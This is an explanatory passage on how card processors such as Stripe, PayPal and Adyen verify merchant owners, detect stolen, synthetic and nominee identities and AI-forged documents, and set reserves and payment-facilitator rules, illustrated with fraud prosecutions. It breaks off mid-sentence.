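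Stripe's guidance is inconsistent about which owners' identities the company checks. *2026 Updated Verification Requirements for Europe* tells platforms (the marketplaces and booking sites that sign up sellers) that representatives, owners and directors will all undergo enhanced identity checks. The technical guide limits identity checks on owners to accounts that Stripe's risk model classes as high-risk. If the technical guide is right, Stripe may confirm that a low-risk company's register lists someone as an owner without checking that person's identity.

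Stripe also gives different reasons for the changes. Its technical guide refers to European regulations, but in its answers for platforms Stripe says that no specific law is driving the changes and attributes them to improvements in its own programme, made in discussion with the Irish and British regulators. Both explanations can be true, because the legal duty to identify owners is older than the changes, and Stripe appears to have altered how thoroughly it carries out that duty.

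### How PayPal and Adyen compare

PayPal and Adyen ask for information about much the same people but use different terms for them. PayPal's system for partners that sign up merchants has fields for a primary individual, beneficial owners and office bearers such as directors. Adyen gives each person a role, such as owner, controlling person, director or signatory.

Adyen's signatory is someone with the power to sign for the company. In most countries, Stripe's representative is whoever submits the application and declares that they have authority. Adyen's signatory is therefore closer to the registered officer Stripe looks for in Singapore.

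| | Stripe | PayPal | Adyen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts for the company | A representative, with proof of authority in some countries | A primary individual | A signatory |
| Ownership threshold | 25% or more in the US and Singapore; more than 25% in Europe | 25% or more in the US | 25% or more in the US; more than 25% in the EU |
| When no owner qualifies | A controller in the US; directors in most of Europe | A controller in the US | A controlling person, such as a senior manager |
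| Directors | Always in the UK and Singapore; elsewhere in Europe mainly when no owner qualifies | Where local rules require them | Where local rules require them |
| If information is missing | Stripe can pause payments, payouts or both | PayPal can limit sending, receiving or withdrawing money | Adyen can disable the affected function after a deadline |

Identification requirements often depend more on national rules than on the choice of processor. A Stripe representative in Brazil must be an adult resident with a Brazilian taxpayer number, and Stripe won't accept a passport number in its place. Stripe generally requires a passport to prove the identity of anyone linked to an account who lives outside the account's country, so a director living abroad may need one when a local colleague doesn't.

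In Singapore, unlike in the US, Stripe fills in the owners and directors from the national register. An applicant who changes the ownership list must upload a document that supports the change.

### When a person is missing or unverified

A processor can stop a merchant from taking payments, or let it keep selling while holding back the money. Stripe uses both, depending on the country and whether the account is new.

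| Situation at Stripe | What stops | When |
|---|---|---|
| New European account with required details missing | Card payments | From the start |
| Existing European account still unverified | Payouts, and possibly other functions | After the account's own due date, between July and 31 October 2026 |
| Brazilian business or representative with a suspended tax number | Stripe restricts payments | After about 30 days |
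| Brazilian business with a cancelled tax number, or representative recorded as dead | All functions | Immediately |
| Singapore representative who no longer holds office | Possibly payments or payouts | Stripe gives no fixed period |
| Any business that does not promptly answer a request for information | Any or all services | Stripe may act immediately |

In Europe, platforms that signed up only individuals had to meet the new requirements for new accounts from 1 April 2026, while those that also signed up companies had until 1 May.

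me&u's *Verifying your business details with Stripe UK*, written for venues that take orders through the me&u platform, shows what a payout pause involves. Venues that had not verified their owners and directors by 30 September could continue to trade, but their payouts would stop until they did. A workshop business selling 200 tickets a month at $100 would build up about $40,000 in unpaid sales over two months, before fees, while still having to pay for rooms and teachers.

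Pausing payouts is a fairly safe way for the processor to wait for a missing owner to be identified. The processor keeps the money from new sales and can use it to cover refunds if the owner is never identified. It can't recover money it paid out before the due date in the same way, and this may be most of the money if the account has been open for years.

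## Testing whether the identity is real

A complete application can still name the wrong person. Suppose the workshop company applies with Ana as its owner, controller and representative, and something about the application is dishonest. The reviewer could be facing any of these problems:

- **A stolen identity.** Ana exists, but somebody else is applying with her name, date of birth and Social Security number. She has never heard of the company.
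- **A synthetic identity.** There is no Ana, though her tax number may belong to a real person.
- **A nominee.** Ana exists and signed the form herself, for a fee. Somebody else runs the company and takes the money.
- **A genuine owner with bad intent.** Ana owns and runs the company, as the form says, but doesn't mean to hold any workshops.

Some applicants use a false identity, either stolen or synthetic. A nominee applies under her real identity, but her stated role in the business is false. When a dishonest owner applies as himself, all the information about people on the form is true.

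### What each check can reveal

| Check | Stolen identity | Synthetic identity | Nominee | Dishonest owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database match | Passes, because the details are real | Fails if the details don't belong together | Passes | Passes |
| Document inspection | Catches a forgery, but not the victim's own document | Catches a forgery | Passes | Passes |
| Face comparison with a liveness test | Catches an impostor who doesn't match the victim's photo | Passes if the document shows the applicant's face | Passes | Passes |
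| Device and bank-account links | Can connect the applicant to other accounts | Can connect the applicant to other accounts | Can point to the hidden controller | Can point to an account closed earlier |
| Manual call | Settles the matter if the reviewer reaches the real person | Can expose gaps in the invented history | Can expose ignorance of the business | Reveals little |

A database match shows only that a set of details belongs together, so it works best against crudely invented identities. FATF, the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, describes a harder case in *Artificial Intelligence and Deepfakes*. Criminals in one country merged details from stolen documents with their own, and these "hybrid" identities passed both customer checks and facial recognition.

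Links between accounts, such as a shared device or bank account, can show that two supposedly separate merchants are connected, but not who they are. The connection may be innocent, such as a bookkeeper who manages accounts for several shops. This evidence is also limited for first-time fraudsters, because they have no earlier account to link to.

How useful a call is depends on whom the reviewer calls and what they ask. Mastercard's *Stopping scam sites* advises acquirers to confirm that a merchant's contact details are consistent across public sources. If the reviewer calls Ana on a number they found independently and she has never heard of the company, they have found a stolen identity. A number from the application form is much less useful because whoever filled in the form can answer the call.

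### How accurate the checks are

Some of the best independent measurements come from the Remote Identity Validation Rally, in which the US Department of Homeland Security tested vendors' systems at a laboratory in Maryland. The department set a minimum threshold and a stricter goal for each measure.

The Department of Homeland Security tested seven document inspection systems on genuine documents from Maryland and California and on fakes obtained through its own investigators' laboratory. According to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*, five systems accepted too many fakes to meet the threshold, four rejected too many genuine documents, and only one met the threshold on both counts.

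One system rejected 0.6% of genuine documents but accepted 13.8% of fakes. Another rejected more than 97% of genuine documents and still accepted over 10% of fakes. If 1,000 people applied to a processor and 20 of them sent forgeries, the first system would turn away about six honest applicants and let through about three forgers, while the second would turn away about 950 honest applicants and still let through about two forgers. These rates come from the documents of two US states, and a processor that accepts passports from dozens of countries has a harder job.

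Face comparison did much better. The department tested 16 systems on 1,632 volunteers using three models of phone, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that ten of the 16 met every threshold, but three failed to recognise the right person more than half the time. On the median system, false matches were 11 times as common when the impostor was demographically similar to the person on the document. Shufti, one of the five vendors that met every goal, counted 50 false matches in 250,000 such comparisons.

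A liveness test checks that the camera is recording a living person and not a photograph, mask or video. Active systems ask the user to do something, while passive ones don't. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* covers six active and 12 passive systems, of which only four kept the share of accepted fakes within the threshold. Paravision's passive system accepted 1.7% of fakes, rejected fewer than 0.5% of real people and took 2.3 seconds. One active system accepted no fakes but rejected about 6% of real people.

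Multiplying these error rates together would understate the chance that a fraud gets past all three checks, because not every fraud has to defeat every check. If a forged document carries the applicant's own photograph, the applicant correctly passes the face comparison and the liveness test. Only the document check can then detect the forgery, and on the lenient system it misses about one in seven. If the document is genuine but stolen, it correctly passes the document check, and the face comparison has to detect the impostor.

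### AI-generated documents and faces

FinCEN (2024) warned that financial institutions had been reporting more suspected AI-generated media since 2023, often altered or invented identity documents. Criminals had used such documents to open accounts and then laundered the proceeds of other frauds through those accounts. Institutions often found the fakes only when they re-examined the documents a customer had supplied to open an account. A reverse image search, for example, may turn up the customer's photograph in an online gallery of AI-generated faces.

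FinCEN recommends live audio or video checks but acknowledges that AI tools can generate the responses. The fake may still contain inconsistencies, so people using one tend to avoid the check. Repeated reports of technical faults and requests to switch to another means of communication are therefore warning signs. Some verification systems also flag webcam software that can play a recording in place of live video. This matters because the rally's liveness track tested fakes shown to a camera, and its error rates don't cover images that bypass the camera.

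*From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (Das, Pavan Kumar C and Ramachandra, 2026) measured how well software detects AI-edited documents. The researchers made 140 fake identity cards, with text and portraits altered by generative AI, and photographed each printed card with four devices. They tested nine publicly available detectors and AI models, none of them trained on these fakes, on the resulting 560 images and 136 images of genuine documents. At their standard settings, the nine accepted between 24% and 37% of the fakes. When the researchers tightened the settings until only 1% of fakes got through, all nine rejected more than 70% of the genuine documents.

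The sample was small, and four photographs of the same card are not independent tests. The general-purpose models tested, versions of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, are no longer the strongest available, and a specialist product may do better. Even so, a processor would be unwise to rely on any of the nine alone.

Vinogradov (2026), in *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?*, is less alarmed. He inspected the output of several image generators as a document examiner would and concluded that they imitate a document's look but not its physical construction, such as the texture left by a particular printing method. His study is qualitative and gives no error rates. He also thinks that OnlyFake, the best-known online seller of fake documents, probably filled in ready-made templates rather than relying mainly on AI.

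These findings are compatible. Vinogradov asked whether a fake would survive expert examination, but a processor often has only a phone photograph and very little time. Das and colleagues also started their fakes from reconstructed templates and used AI for the details. A processor's losses don't depend on which tool the forger used, and the trade is large. OnlyFake's creator admitted selling more than 10,000 digital fakes, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Creator Of “OnlyFake” Charged And Pleads Guilty*. The security company Bitdefender says OnlyFake offered driving licences for all 50 US states and passports from about 56 other countries.

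Das and colleagues found that in 200 attempts to alter text on documents with AI, the generated characters were correct in 98% of English fields but only 12% of Chinese and 6% of Bengali ones. A reviewer who reads the script can spot these errors for now, but better image models could remove them.

Losses from synthetic identity fraud are hard to estimate reliably because an invented person never reports the fraud, and a lender can easily mistake the loss for ordinary bad debt. FinCEN's alert defines the term but gives no loss figure. Das and colleagues cite an estimate of more than $35 billion a year worldwide, which covers far more than merchant accounts.

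### Companies built on school report cards

A group of fraudsters obtained more than 200 stolen report cards with pupils' names and Social Security numbers from a school district in Sacramento, California. Between 2011 and 2014, the group used this information to create about 71 companies, with names such as "Walt Mart" and "Chevran", according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Defendant in International Credit Card Scheme with 71 Shell Companies*. The group opened merchant accounts with American Express and charged about 119,000 stolen card numbers.

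The charges were mostly between $15 and $30, small enough for many cardholders to miss. The companies had working phone lines, where the group refunded people who complained so that they wouldn't go to American Express. In *United States v. Kirilyuk* (2022), the Ninth Circuit put the actual loss at $1.4 million, or about $20,000 per company, and the intended loss at $3.4 million.

A database match would only have confirmed that the pupils' names and numbers belonged together. It would have been better to compare an applicant's face with a genuine photograph of the pupil, or to ask why a teenager owned an online shop. The imitation names were another warning.

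Checks by other banks offered limited protection too. The group moved the money through accounts in the names of other identity-theft victims and of Russian students who had opened them while visiting California and then gone home. The students were real customers when their banks accepted them. When a processor discovers a stolen identity, it can record this on MATCH under reason code 14, so that the victim isn't mistaken for the culprit.

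### The CardReady signers

The most instructive prosecution for a reviewer involves people who willingly lent their names. CardReady, a sales agent in Los Angeles, found merchants and sent their applications to another sales organisation, which passed the acceptable ones to a processor and a bank. In about 2012 its chief executive, Brandon Becker, made a deal with E.M. Systems, a Florida telemarketing business that sold debt relief by cold call. The bank's guidelines prohibited these sales, and Becker knew the sales would bring far more chargebacks than the guidelines allowed.

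Becker kept E.M. Systems off the forms by having CardReady set up about 26 sham companies, each headed by a "signer" paid a small fee to sign the paperwork. The signers typically had no business of their own and knew nothing about E.M. Systems. Over roughly two years, the scheme took more than $19 million from nearly 20,000 people, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *CEO Of CardReady LLC Sentenced To Seven Years In Prison*. That averages about $730,000 per sham company and $950 per victim.

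The first visible signs of trouble came from customers. The processor repeatedly told CardReady to close individual accounts because of excessive chargebacks and reports of prohibited sales. Each time, CardReady quickly opened a replacement under another signer, and the processor did not find the business behind the accounts. Spreading the sales over many accounts, a form of transaction laundering, also kept E.M. Systems out of the programmes for monitoring high chargeback rates.

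CardReady did the same for more than 30 other clients, using over 270 signers and more than 800 accounts between about 2012 and 2016. Becker pleaded guilty in 2024 and received his seven-year sentence in April 2025. The U.S. Department of Justice alleges that the defendants in a Utah case about dietary supplements similarly paid "straw owners" for the use of their personal information to obtain merchant accounts.

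### Why a nominee passes, and what gives one away

A signer passes the identity checks because she is who she claims to be, and if she has never run a business before, a MATCH search on her name finds nothing. None of these checks establishes who decides what the company sells or where its money goes. A business run entirely by software could pass them if one willing person signed for it.

A borrowed name is easier to spot once the account is active, because the hidden controller has to operate it and collect the money. FinCEN and FATF list warning signs for accounts opened with fake identities, and several of them apply equally well to nominees:

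- Several merchants use the same device, or someone logs in from a place that doesn't fit the owner's profile.
- Similar accounts behave as if one person were coordinating them.
- Money leaves as soon as it arrives, in ways that are difficult to reverse.
- A new account suddenly has a high volume of payments or chargebacks.

The CardReady case suggests further checks. Signers averaged about three accounts each, so searching for other companies headed by the same person might have exposed some of them. A processor could also have asked why one sales agent kept bringing in new companies just after the processor had closed similar ones. It could have phoned the signers too, since a signer who knew nothing about the business would have struggled to explain what it sold, who its suppliers were and who received its profits.

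FinCEN says that no single indicator is conclusive, but a reviewer who sees two or three of these signs together has good reason to hold payouts and call the named owner. Processors don't always check this carefully. Mastercard's *Building digital trust by combating scams and fraudulent merchants* (2025) acknowledges that some may lack the resources or the incentive to block every fraudulent merchant at the start.

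A dishonest owner may have no hidden controller behind them, so the processor has to judge the business and its payments. Between February 2023 and June 2024, a group in Florida obtained card terminals through legitimate businesses and shell companies and made more than $3.5 million in fraudulent charges. Some charges were to stolen cards, and others were to the cards of associates, who pretended to buy nonexistent goods and later disputed the payments. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Fraud Ring Members Sentenced for $3.5 Million Credit Card Scheme*, the group moved or withdrew the money before the processors could discover the fraud. When the disputes came in, the issuers reversed the charges, and the processors and banks bore the losses.

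## Underwriting the business and setting reserves

A merchant can pass every identity check and still cost its processor a lot of money. Ana may be who she claims to be and fully intend to hold her workshops, then run out of cash while hundreds of customers are waiting. Underwriters therefore estimate how much the processor would have to pay if the merchant stopped trading today, and how likely that is, then decide what security to ask for.

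### Estimating the loss

Adyen's *Deposit* describes a calculation that Adyen runs every day before it pays a merchant. Adyen's exposure is the sum of three amounts:

- **Undelivered orders:** payments for goods or services that customers have not yet received.
- **Refunds:** money the merchant will probably have to return on past sales.
- **Chargebacks:** disputes that Adyen still expects on past sales.

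Adyen then subtracts its coverage. This includes sales money it has not yet paid out, any deposit or bank guarantee, and accepted risk, which is the amount Adyen is prepared to lose.

*Exposure = undelivered orders + expected refunds + expected chargebacks*

*Shortfall = exposure − coverage*

Adyen tolerates a shortfall of up to €10,000. If exposure is €25,000 and coverage is €18,000, the shortfall is €7,000 and Adyen does nothing. If exposure rises to €30,000, the shortfall is €12,000, and Adyen withholds the full €12,000 from the next payout.

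Suppose Ana's workshop company has grown and now takes $100,000 a month for courses that begin 60 days after payment. At any time, customers have paid $200,000, or two months of sales, for courses they haven't yet received. Customers who paid in the four months before that have had their courses, but many could still dispute the charge. If the processor expects, based on Ana's record, that 1% of that $400,000 will be refunded and 0.5% charged back, the exposure rises by $6,000 to $206,000.

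Undelivered orders make up 97% of the total, so a low dispute rate is poor evidence of what a failure would cost. Hayashi, Markiewicz and Sullivan (2016) found that US chargebacks on Visa and Mastercard averaged 6.5 basis points of sales value, which would be $260 on Ana's $400,000. But when a merchant fails, almost every customer still waiting for an order has grounds for a dispute. The FDIC's *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* (2007) notes that a travel agency can leave a great many customers unserved when it closes, while a restaurant leaves few.

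Delivery times also vary within a business. For ticket sellers, airlines and event organisers, Adyen requires the delivery date of each order, because an average could badly misstate the exposure.

### Why a 10% reserve leaves a gap

A rolling reserve is a share of each payment that the processor holds for a fixed time. If Ana's processor holds 10% of her $100,000 in monthly sales for 180 days, it withholds $10,000 a month. From the seventh month it releases as much as it withholds, so the reserve levels off at $60,000. That is $140,000 less than her $200,000 of undelivered orders.

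The gap is wider at the start, because after 60 days Ana already owes $200,000 in courses but the reserve holds only $20,000. Growth also widens it. If her monthly sales doubled after the reserve levelled off, two months later she would owe $400,000 in courses against a reserve of $80,000. A failing company may sell heavily discounted places to raise cash, so its sales can rise just before it collapses. WooCommerce, which makes software for online shops, lists an unexplained sharp increase in volume among Stripe's reasons for imposing a reserve.

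With steady sales, a rolling reserve covers all undelivered orders only if the percentage withheld from each payment is at least the delivery time divided by the holding time. For Ana, that is 60 days divided by 180 days, or a third of every payment. Few small businesses could wait six months for a third of their income.

A processor may still reasonably accept the gap. At the $1.06 per $100 sale from the first section, the payment companies together earn about $12,700 a year from Ana's company before their own costs. If they could lose $140,000 when her company fails, they break even at about a 9% chance of failure a year. An underwriter who puts the chance at 1% can accept her on these terms, but one who puts it at 15% should refuse or ask for more security.

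### The evidence

An underwriter would naturally start with the company's financial statements. If Ana's company owes customers $200,000 in courses and has $30,000 in cash, it has spent most of its customers' money and needs new sales to pay for the courses it has already sold. Small companies' accounts are often unaudited, so an underwriter may compare them with tax returns.

Recent statements from the merchant's previous processor are harder to embellish. They show actual sales, average payment size and chargebacks, which the underwriter can compare with the forecast on the application. A new business has no such history, and its forecast may be little better than a guess.

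Credit reports can reveal unpaid debts and earlier failures. The OCC also suggests checking the Paydex score, Dun & Bradstreet's rating of how promptly a business pays its suppliers. A credit report on the listed owner is of little use if she is a nominee standing in for the real owner.

Underwriters can check the application against the merchant's website. The OCC expects an online merchant's site to state delivery times, refund terms and the name of the company behind any trading name. If Ana's application states a 60-day wait but her website sells courses six months ahead, the exposure could be closer to $600,000 than $200,000.

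Supplier invoices help show that the merchant can deliver. Stripe's terms for the Philippines, for example, let the company request business invoices and financial statements. Ana could supply an invoice for the rooms she has hired. Invoices are easy to fake and may be unpaid, so a careful reviewer would check with the venue.

The FDIC expects a site inspection to produce photographs and a written report, and is wary of inspectors with a financial interest in the outcome. A visit can confirm that a shop has stock, but it reveals little about a company that hires rooms by the day. The OCC's minimum standards allow another form of verification in place of a visit.

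All of this evidence goes out of date. Stripe requires merchants to report promptly if they become insolvent or expect to, but a merchant in trouble has a strong reason not to report it, since doing so could lead to a larger reserve.

### Reserve terms at Stripe, PayPal and Adyen

Stripe does not publish a standard reserve percentage. According to Stripe's *Reserves*, it emails the merchant the amount or percentage and how long the reserve will last. A few days before the period ends, Stripe reviews the account and may remove, reduce, increase or extend the reserve. In rare cases it keeps a reserve indefinitely. Platforms can also set reserves for their own sellers, but Stripe limits those to 180 days.

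PayPal's US user agreement gives 10% held for 90 days as an example of a rolling reserve. PayPal can also require a minimum balance, which the merchant either pays at once or builds up from sales. At Braintree, a processor owned by PayPal, the usual range is 1% to 20%, with a default of 5%. PayPal's *Rolling reserves* lists holding periods of 30, 60, 90 or 120 days, with 60 as the default.

Adyen generally uses a deposit that rises and falls with its daily estimate of exposure. It is also piloting rolling reserves for sellers on platforms. Adyen's *Rolling reserves* (2025) gives the example of a 10% reserve held for 30 days.

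Applied to Ana's company, these terms would cover the following shares of its undelivered orders:

| Reserve | Levels off at | Share of $200,000 covered |
|---|---|---|
| Adyen's pilot example: 10% for 30 days | $10,000 | 5% |
| Braintree's default: 5% for 60 days | $10,000 | 5% |
| PayPal's example: 10% for 90 days | $30,000 | 15% |
| 10% for 180 days | $60,000 | 30% |
| Top of Braintree's usual range: 20% for 120 days | $80,000 | 40% |

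These are defaults and examples, and an underwriter who knew about the 60-day wait would probably ask Ana for more. A 30-day reserve is especially unsuitable for her business because it releases the money from each sale a month before the customer's course begins.

### Choosing the security

| Instrument | Applied to Ana's company | Cost to the merchant | Protection for the processor |
|---|---|---|---|
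| Rolling reserve | 10% for 180 days builds up to $60,000 | A tenth of its sales income for six months, then $60,000 tied up | Grows with sales, but is small in the first weeks |
| Upfront reserve | $60,000 before the first sale | It must find the cash before it earns any | Works from the first day, but does not grow with sales |
| Capped reserve | 5% of sales until it reaches $5,000, after one month | Small and soon over | Covers routine chargebacks but not a collapse |
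| Delayed payout | A 14-day delay holds about $47,000 | It must pay for rooms and teachers from other money | Gives time to spot fraud while the money is still there |
| Payout after delivery | Holds about $200,000 | It must finance every course itself | Covers all undelivered orders |
| Volume cap | A limit of $50,000 a month halves undelivered orders | It turns away half its sales | Limits the largest possible loss |
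| Personal guarantee | Ana promises to repay losses up to an agreed sum | No cash at first, but her own assets are at risk | Worth only what the processor can collect from her |

The best safeguard depends on whether the processor is more worried about fraud or the merchant's business failing. If a fraudster took $100,000 in the first month and disappeared, a 10% rolling reserve would hold only $10,000 of it, but a 14-day payout delay would hold about $47,000. For merchants with low volumes in low-risk industries, Adyen uses a settlement delay in place of a deposit.

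Ana could close her $140,000 gap without putting up new cash. If she took payment 30 days before each course, undelivered orders would fall to $100,000, and the $60,000 reserve would leave $40,000 uncovered. A 14-day payout delay would cover the rest by holding another $42,000, which is 14 days of sales less the tenth already in the reserve. She would have to wait longer for her money, and some customers might not book if they couldn't secure a place early.

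Adyen similarly advises merchants that a subscription business billing at the end of the month has no undelivered orders, while one billing at the start has up to 30 days' worth. One edition of its merchant terms also bars merchants from taking payment for anything due more than 12 months later.

A third party can also agree to cover what the merchant owes. Stripe may ask for a personal guarantee, a guarantee from a parent company or bank, or a letter of credit. It must tell the merchant the amount required and the reason, and it can suspend the merchant's account if the merchant doesn't provide it. Adyen treats a bank guarantee as equivalent to cash, but the merchant must persuade a bank to issue one and will normally pay for it.

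In FIS's *Airline & Travel Payments 2025*, a director of the insurance marketplace AkinovA, who has an interest in selling insurance, argues that it can replace holdbacks (money a processor withholds) and free the merchant's cash. But the FDIC warns that chargeback policies often contain significant exclusions and that an insurer may be unable to pay after a large loss.

A personal guarantee costs a processor nothing to hold but can be expensive to enforce. The OCC says larger processors employ collectors who negotiate with a failed merchant's principals or sue them. If Ana guaranteed $140,000 but had only $20,000 in savings and no other assets, the guarantee would cover about a seventh of that amount, though it might still make her less willing to walk away.

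### When Direct Air stopped flying

Direct Air, a charter airline based in Myrtle Beach, South Carolina, suspended flights in March 2012, at the start of the spring-break rush, and filed for bankruptcy on 15 March. According to Digital Transactions, it listed assets of at most $1 million and debts of between $10 million and $50 million. JetPay, a sales organisation working for Merrick Bank, handled Direct Air's card payments. JetPay said it paid close to $3 million in chargebacks between 10 and 18 March, The Green Sheet reports.

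Federal rules required Direct Air to keep passengers' money in an escrow account until it paid the airline operating the flight, according to Travel Weekly's *Uncertainty over refunds surrounds Direct Air's bankruptcy*. JetPay expected reimbursement from that account, but after the bankruptcy filing, Valley National, the bank that held it, refused JetPay's requests. Meanwhile, the Department of Transportation was telling passengers to seek refunds from their card companies. An underwriter who had counted the escrow money as coverage would have estimated a small shortfall, even though JetPay couldn't draw on that money when the chargebacks arrived.

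Deposits under a processor's own control can also be far too small. When the travel company Thomas Cook collapsed, its acquirer reportedly held £50 million in deposits. *Travel Merchant Account*, a page by Chargebacks911, which sells chargeback services, put the expected chargebacks at more than ten times that. In retail, the fraud-prevention company Sardine puts the estimated chargeback exposure from Perch's collapse at around $50 million.

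Such losses can also cause the acquirer to fail. The FDIC cites National State Bank of Metropolis, Illinois, which regulators closed in December 2000 after losses used up its capital. Poor control of its merchant processing had contributed to those losses.

### Reserves imposed on open accounts

A processor may impose a reserve on a merchant that started without one. PayPal can do so "at any time" if it believes the risk may be high, and Stripe emails the merchant when it applies one. Both promise to tell the merchant the terms, but neither promises advance warning. Stripe can also fund a reserve by debiting the merchant's bank account, so it may be able to take money the merchant has already moved out of Stripe. According to PayPal, Braintree can withhold an entire payout after a sudden rise in chargebacks.

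If Ana's profit margin is 10%, a new 10% reserve withholds an amount equal to all her profit for six months. She eventually gets the money back, but she has to pay teachers and landlords in the meantime. A processor that imposes a reserve because a business looks weak can therefore help cause the failure it is trying to protect itself against.

Airlines have faced large holdbacks from card processors. Collyer Bristow (2019), a law firm, cites press reports that Flybe's card processor had worsened the British airline's cash-flow problems. Skift (2020) reports that holdbacks forced Norwegian Air to raise an extra $350 million in February 2019. Flybe was already in financial trouble when its holdbacks began, and the pandemic had started by the time it collapsed in March 2020, so the holdbacks may have hastened its collapse without being the main cause.

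The opposite policy, holding enough to cover the full potential loss, is expensive for the merchant. According to American Banker's *Acquirers get tough on airlines*, American Express aimed to hold enough to cover every unused ticket if an airline went into liquidation. In 2004, the year it filed for bankruptcy a second time, US Airways had to set aside another $64 million under its agreement with American Express.

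A reserve can be harder to challenge when the processor keeps its reasoning secret. PayPal says that its decisions may rest on confidential criteria and that it has no obligation to disclose how it manages risk. But in the edition of its terms mentioned above, Adyen agrees to give the merchant its assumptions and calculations on request. It also agrees to consider the merchant's views, where reasonably possible, before it revises its estimate of undelivered orders.

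Processors defend reserves by citing their own liability. Stripe concedes that the process "can be painful" but says it lifts a reserve if there are no losses to cover. Some merchants can appeal. Square reviews its reserves after at least six months, even if the merchant doesn't ask.

A processor has good reason not to warn a merchant it suspects of fraud, because the merchant could empty the account first. That reason is much weaker for an honest merchant who disclosed long delivery times on the application. The processor could have set the reserve when it accepted the business, and Ana could have planned for it.

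### Which instruments need a human

Reserves, payout delays and volume caps involve only money, so they could work for a business run entirely by software. If such a business put up $200,000 in advance, Ana's processor would have very little credit risk. The business could also supply accounts, invoices and a processing history, but not an owner's credit report.

A bank guarantee does not require an individual to promise the processor their own money, but the bank will want to know who would repay it. It may ask the owner for security, and the owner would then bear the loss. A parent company's guarantee depends on that company's assets and need not put any individual's money at risk.

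The personal guarantee is the only instrument in the table that makes an individual liable for the loss, but a nominee can easily sign one. It therefore offers little protection unless the underwriter checks what the signer owns. Asking for one can still be useful, because a nominee who lent her name for a small fee may refuse to be liable for $140,000.

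## Instant onboarding by payment facilitators

A payment facilitator can often let a small business take its first card payment within minutes, while an underwriter who wants tax returns, supplier invoices and statements from a previous processor may need days to approve a merchant. The facilitator runs a few automatic checks at the start and leaves others until the merchant has taken a certain amount of money or a certain time has passed. Until then, it is liable for a merchant it has only partly checked.

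### One acquirer, many merchants

The facilitator negotiates with an acquirer once and can then sign up many merchants, who accept its standard terms online. The acquirer saves the most on merchants too small to justify doing the paperwork itself. Visa (2020) gives farmers' markets, community events and charities as examples of sellers that begin accepting cards through this model.

The network's rules still require the facilitator to search MATCH and the sanctions lists and establish that Ana's business is genuine before signing her up. Software can do this quickly by comparing her answers with databases. The facilitator has more freedom where the rules are vague, such as on how strong the evidence must be or when to ask for an owner's tax number, and it can put off checks in those areas.

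Merchants often come to a payment facilitator through another company. Stripe Connect is Stripe's service for platforms such as booking sites, whose sellers it calls connected accounts. The platform may collect a seller's details itself, but Stripe verifies them. Stripe estimates that a platform needs 30 to 40 weeks of engineering work to build its own sign-up process, compared with three or four to use Stripe's. Sellers who pass Stripe's checks can still commit fraud, and Stripe tells platforms that they must keep monitoring verified accounts for it.

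### What the networks require of a facilitator

An acquirer must register each facilitator with Mastercard and receive written confirmation before using it. Every year, the acquirer must confirm again that it understands and meets its responsibilities. A facilitator that works with two acquirers needs two registrations. The facilitator must also meet the card industry's data security standards or have a Mastercard-approved plan to do so.

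Visa requires the acquirer to review the facilitator's risks and finances, and bars any facilitator on a list of terminated merchants. Its 2020 rules also required the acquirer to have at least $100 million in equity. Once a facilitator handled more than $50 million a year in Visa payments, the acquirer needed $500 million in equity or had to manage all payments to the merchants itself. This is probably because a large facilitator could fail while holding a lot of other businesses' money.

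Visa used to require facilitators in its CEMEA region, which includes the Middle East and Africa, to have a certificate from Visa and an agreement with it. Visa ended that programme on 13 August 2026, so these facilitators now need only registration by an acquirer.

A facilitator that checks merchants for the acquirer may keep the records of each investigation, but Mastercard requires it to hand them over as soon as the acquirer asks. The facilitator must not submit a payment that it knows or should have known was fraudulent. Payment messages must identify both the facilitator and the merchant, so that each merchant's sales can be identified within the facilitator's total.

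A facilitator may not sign up another facilitator. Without this rule, several companies could stand between the acquirer and a merchant, each relying on the next one's checks.

Ana could also lose the ability to take Mastercard payments without having done anything wrong. If Mastercard deregisters her facilitator, or the facilitator's acquirer loses its licence, every affected merchant's agreement ends automatically and immediately.

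### When a merchant needs an acquirer agreement

Above a certain yearly volume, the merchant must have an agreement with the acquirer itself. Each network counts only payments on its own cards.

| Network | Yearly volume above which the rule applies | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Mastercard, June 2026 | $10 million in Mastercard and Maestro payments | Certain categories of merchant, or extra supervision of the facilitator |
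| Visa, March 2020 | $1 million in the US, Canada, Europe, Australia, New Zealand, India and Hong Kong; $100,000 elsewhere | Exceptions added later for some low-risk categories and established merchants |

Mastercard's June 2025 rules set the same limit. Digital Transactions reported an earlier increase from $100,000 to $1 million. The full Visa Rules take precedence over Visa's 2020 leaflet, so a merchant near the limit should check the current edition of the rules. The exceptions come from *Visa Card Brand Rules Update to Payment Facilitation*, a consultancy's summary of later changes.

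Suppose Ana's company takes $1.2 million a year, including $720,000 on Visa cards and $420,000 on Mastercard. Its Visa sales are below the 2020 US limit. If the company's sales double, its Visa sales will reach $1.44 million and the acquirer must join the agreement, unless an exception applies. Its Mastercard sales would be only $840,000. Even if they passed $10 million, Ana might not need a direct agreement, because Mastercard exempts "schools and educational services" that don't fit another category, and her workshops might qualify.

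Visa lets the facilitator keep processing a merchant's payments and receiving its money after the merchant signs a direct agreement, so Ana might notice little beyond a new contract.

For merchants outside the exempt categories, the facilitator can avoid Mastercard's limit only if its acquirer supervises it more closely. The acquirer must be able to see into the facilitator's systems and must review at least 5% of its newly signed merchants each month. If a facilitator signs 10,000 merchants in a month and 50 are fraudulent, a random 5% sample would include only two or three of them. The review is therefore better at showing whether the facilitator's procedures work than at finding individual fraudsters.

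### Due later, due now and overdue

A platform using Stripe Connect can ask for everything at sign-up or only for what Stripe needs immediately. Stripe calls the second approach incremental onboarding. It sorts the missing information into these groups:

| Stripe's label | Meaning | Effect on the account |
|---|---|---|
| Eventually due | Stripe may need the item once the account passes a threshold | None yet |
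| Currently due | The account must supply the item by a deadline | The account works until the deadline |
| Past due | The deadline has passed | Stripe disables the function that depends on the item |

The labels come from Stripe's developer reference, copied in HexDocs' *Stripe.Resources.Capability.Requirements*. An item can also be pending while Stripe checks it.

Stripe's *US connected accounts accepting card payments verification requirement changes* sets these thresholds for tax and identity numbers:

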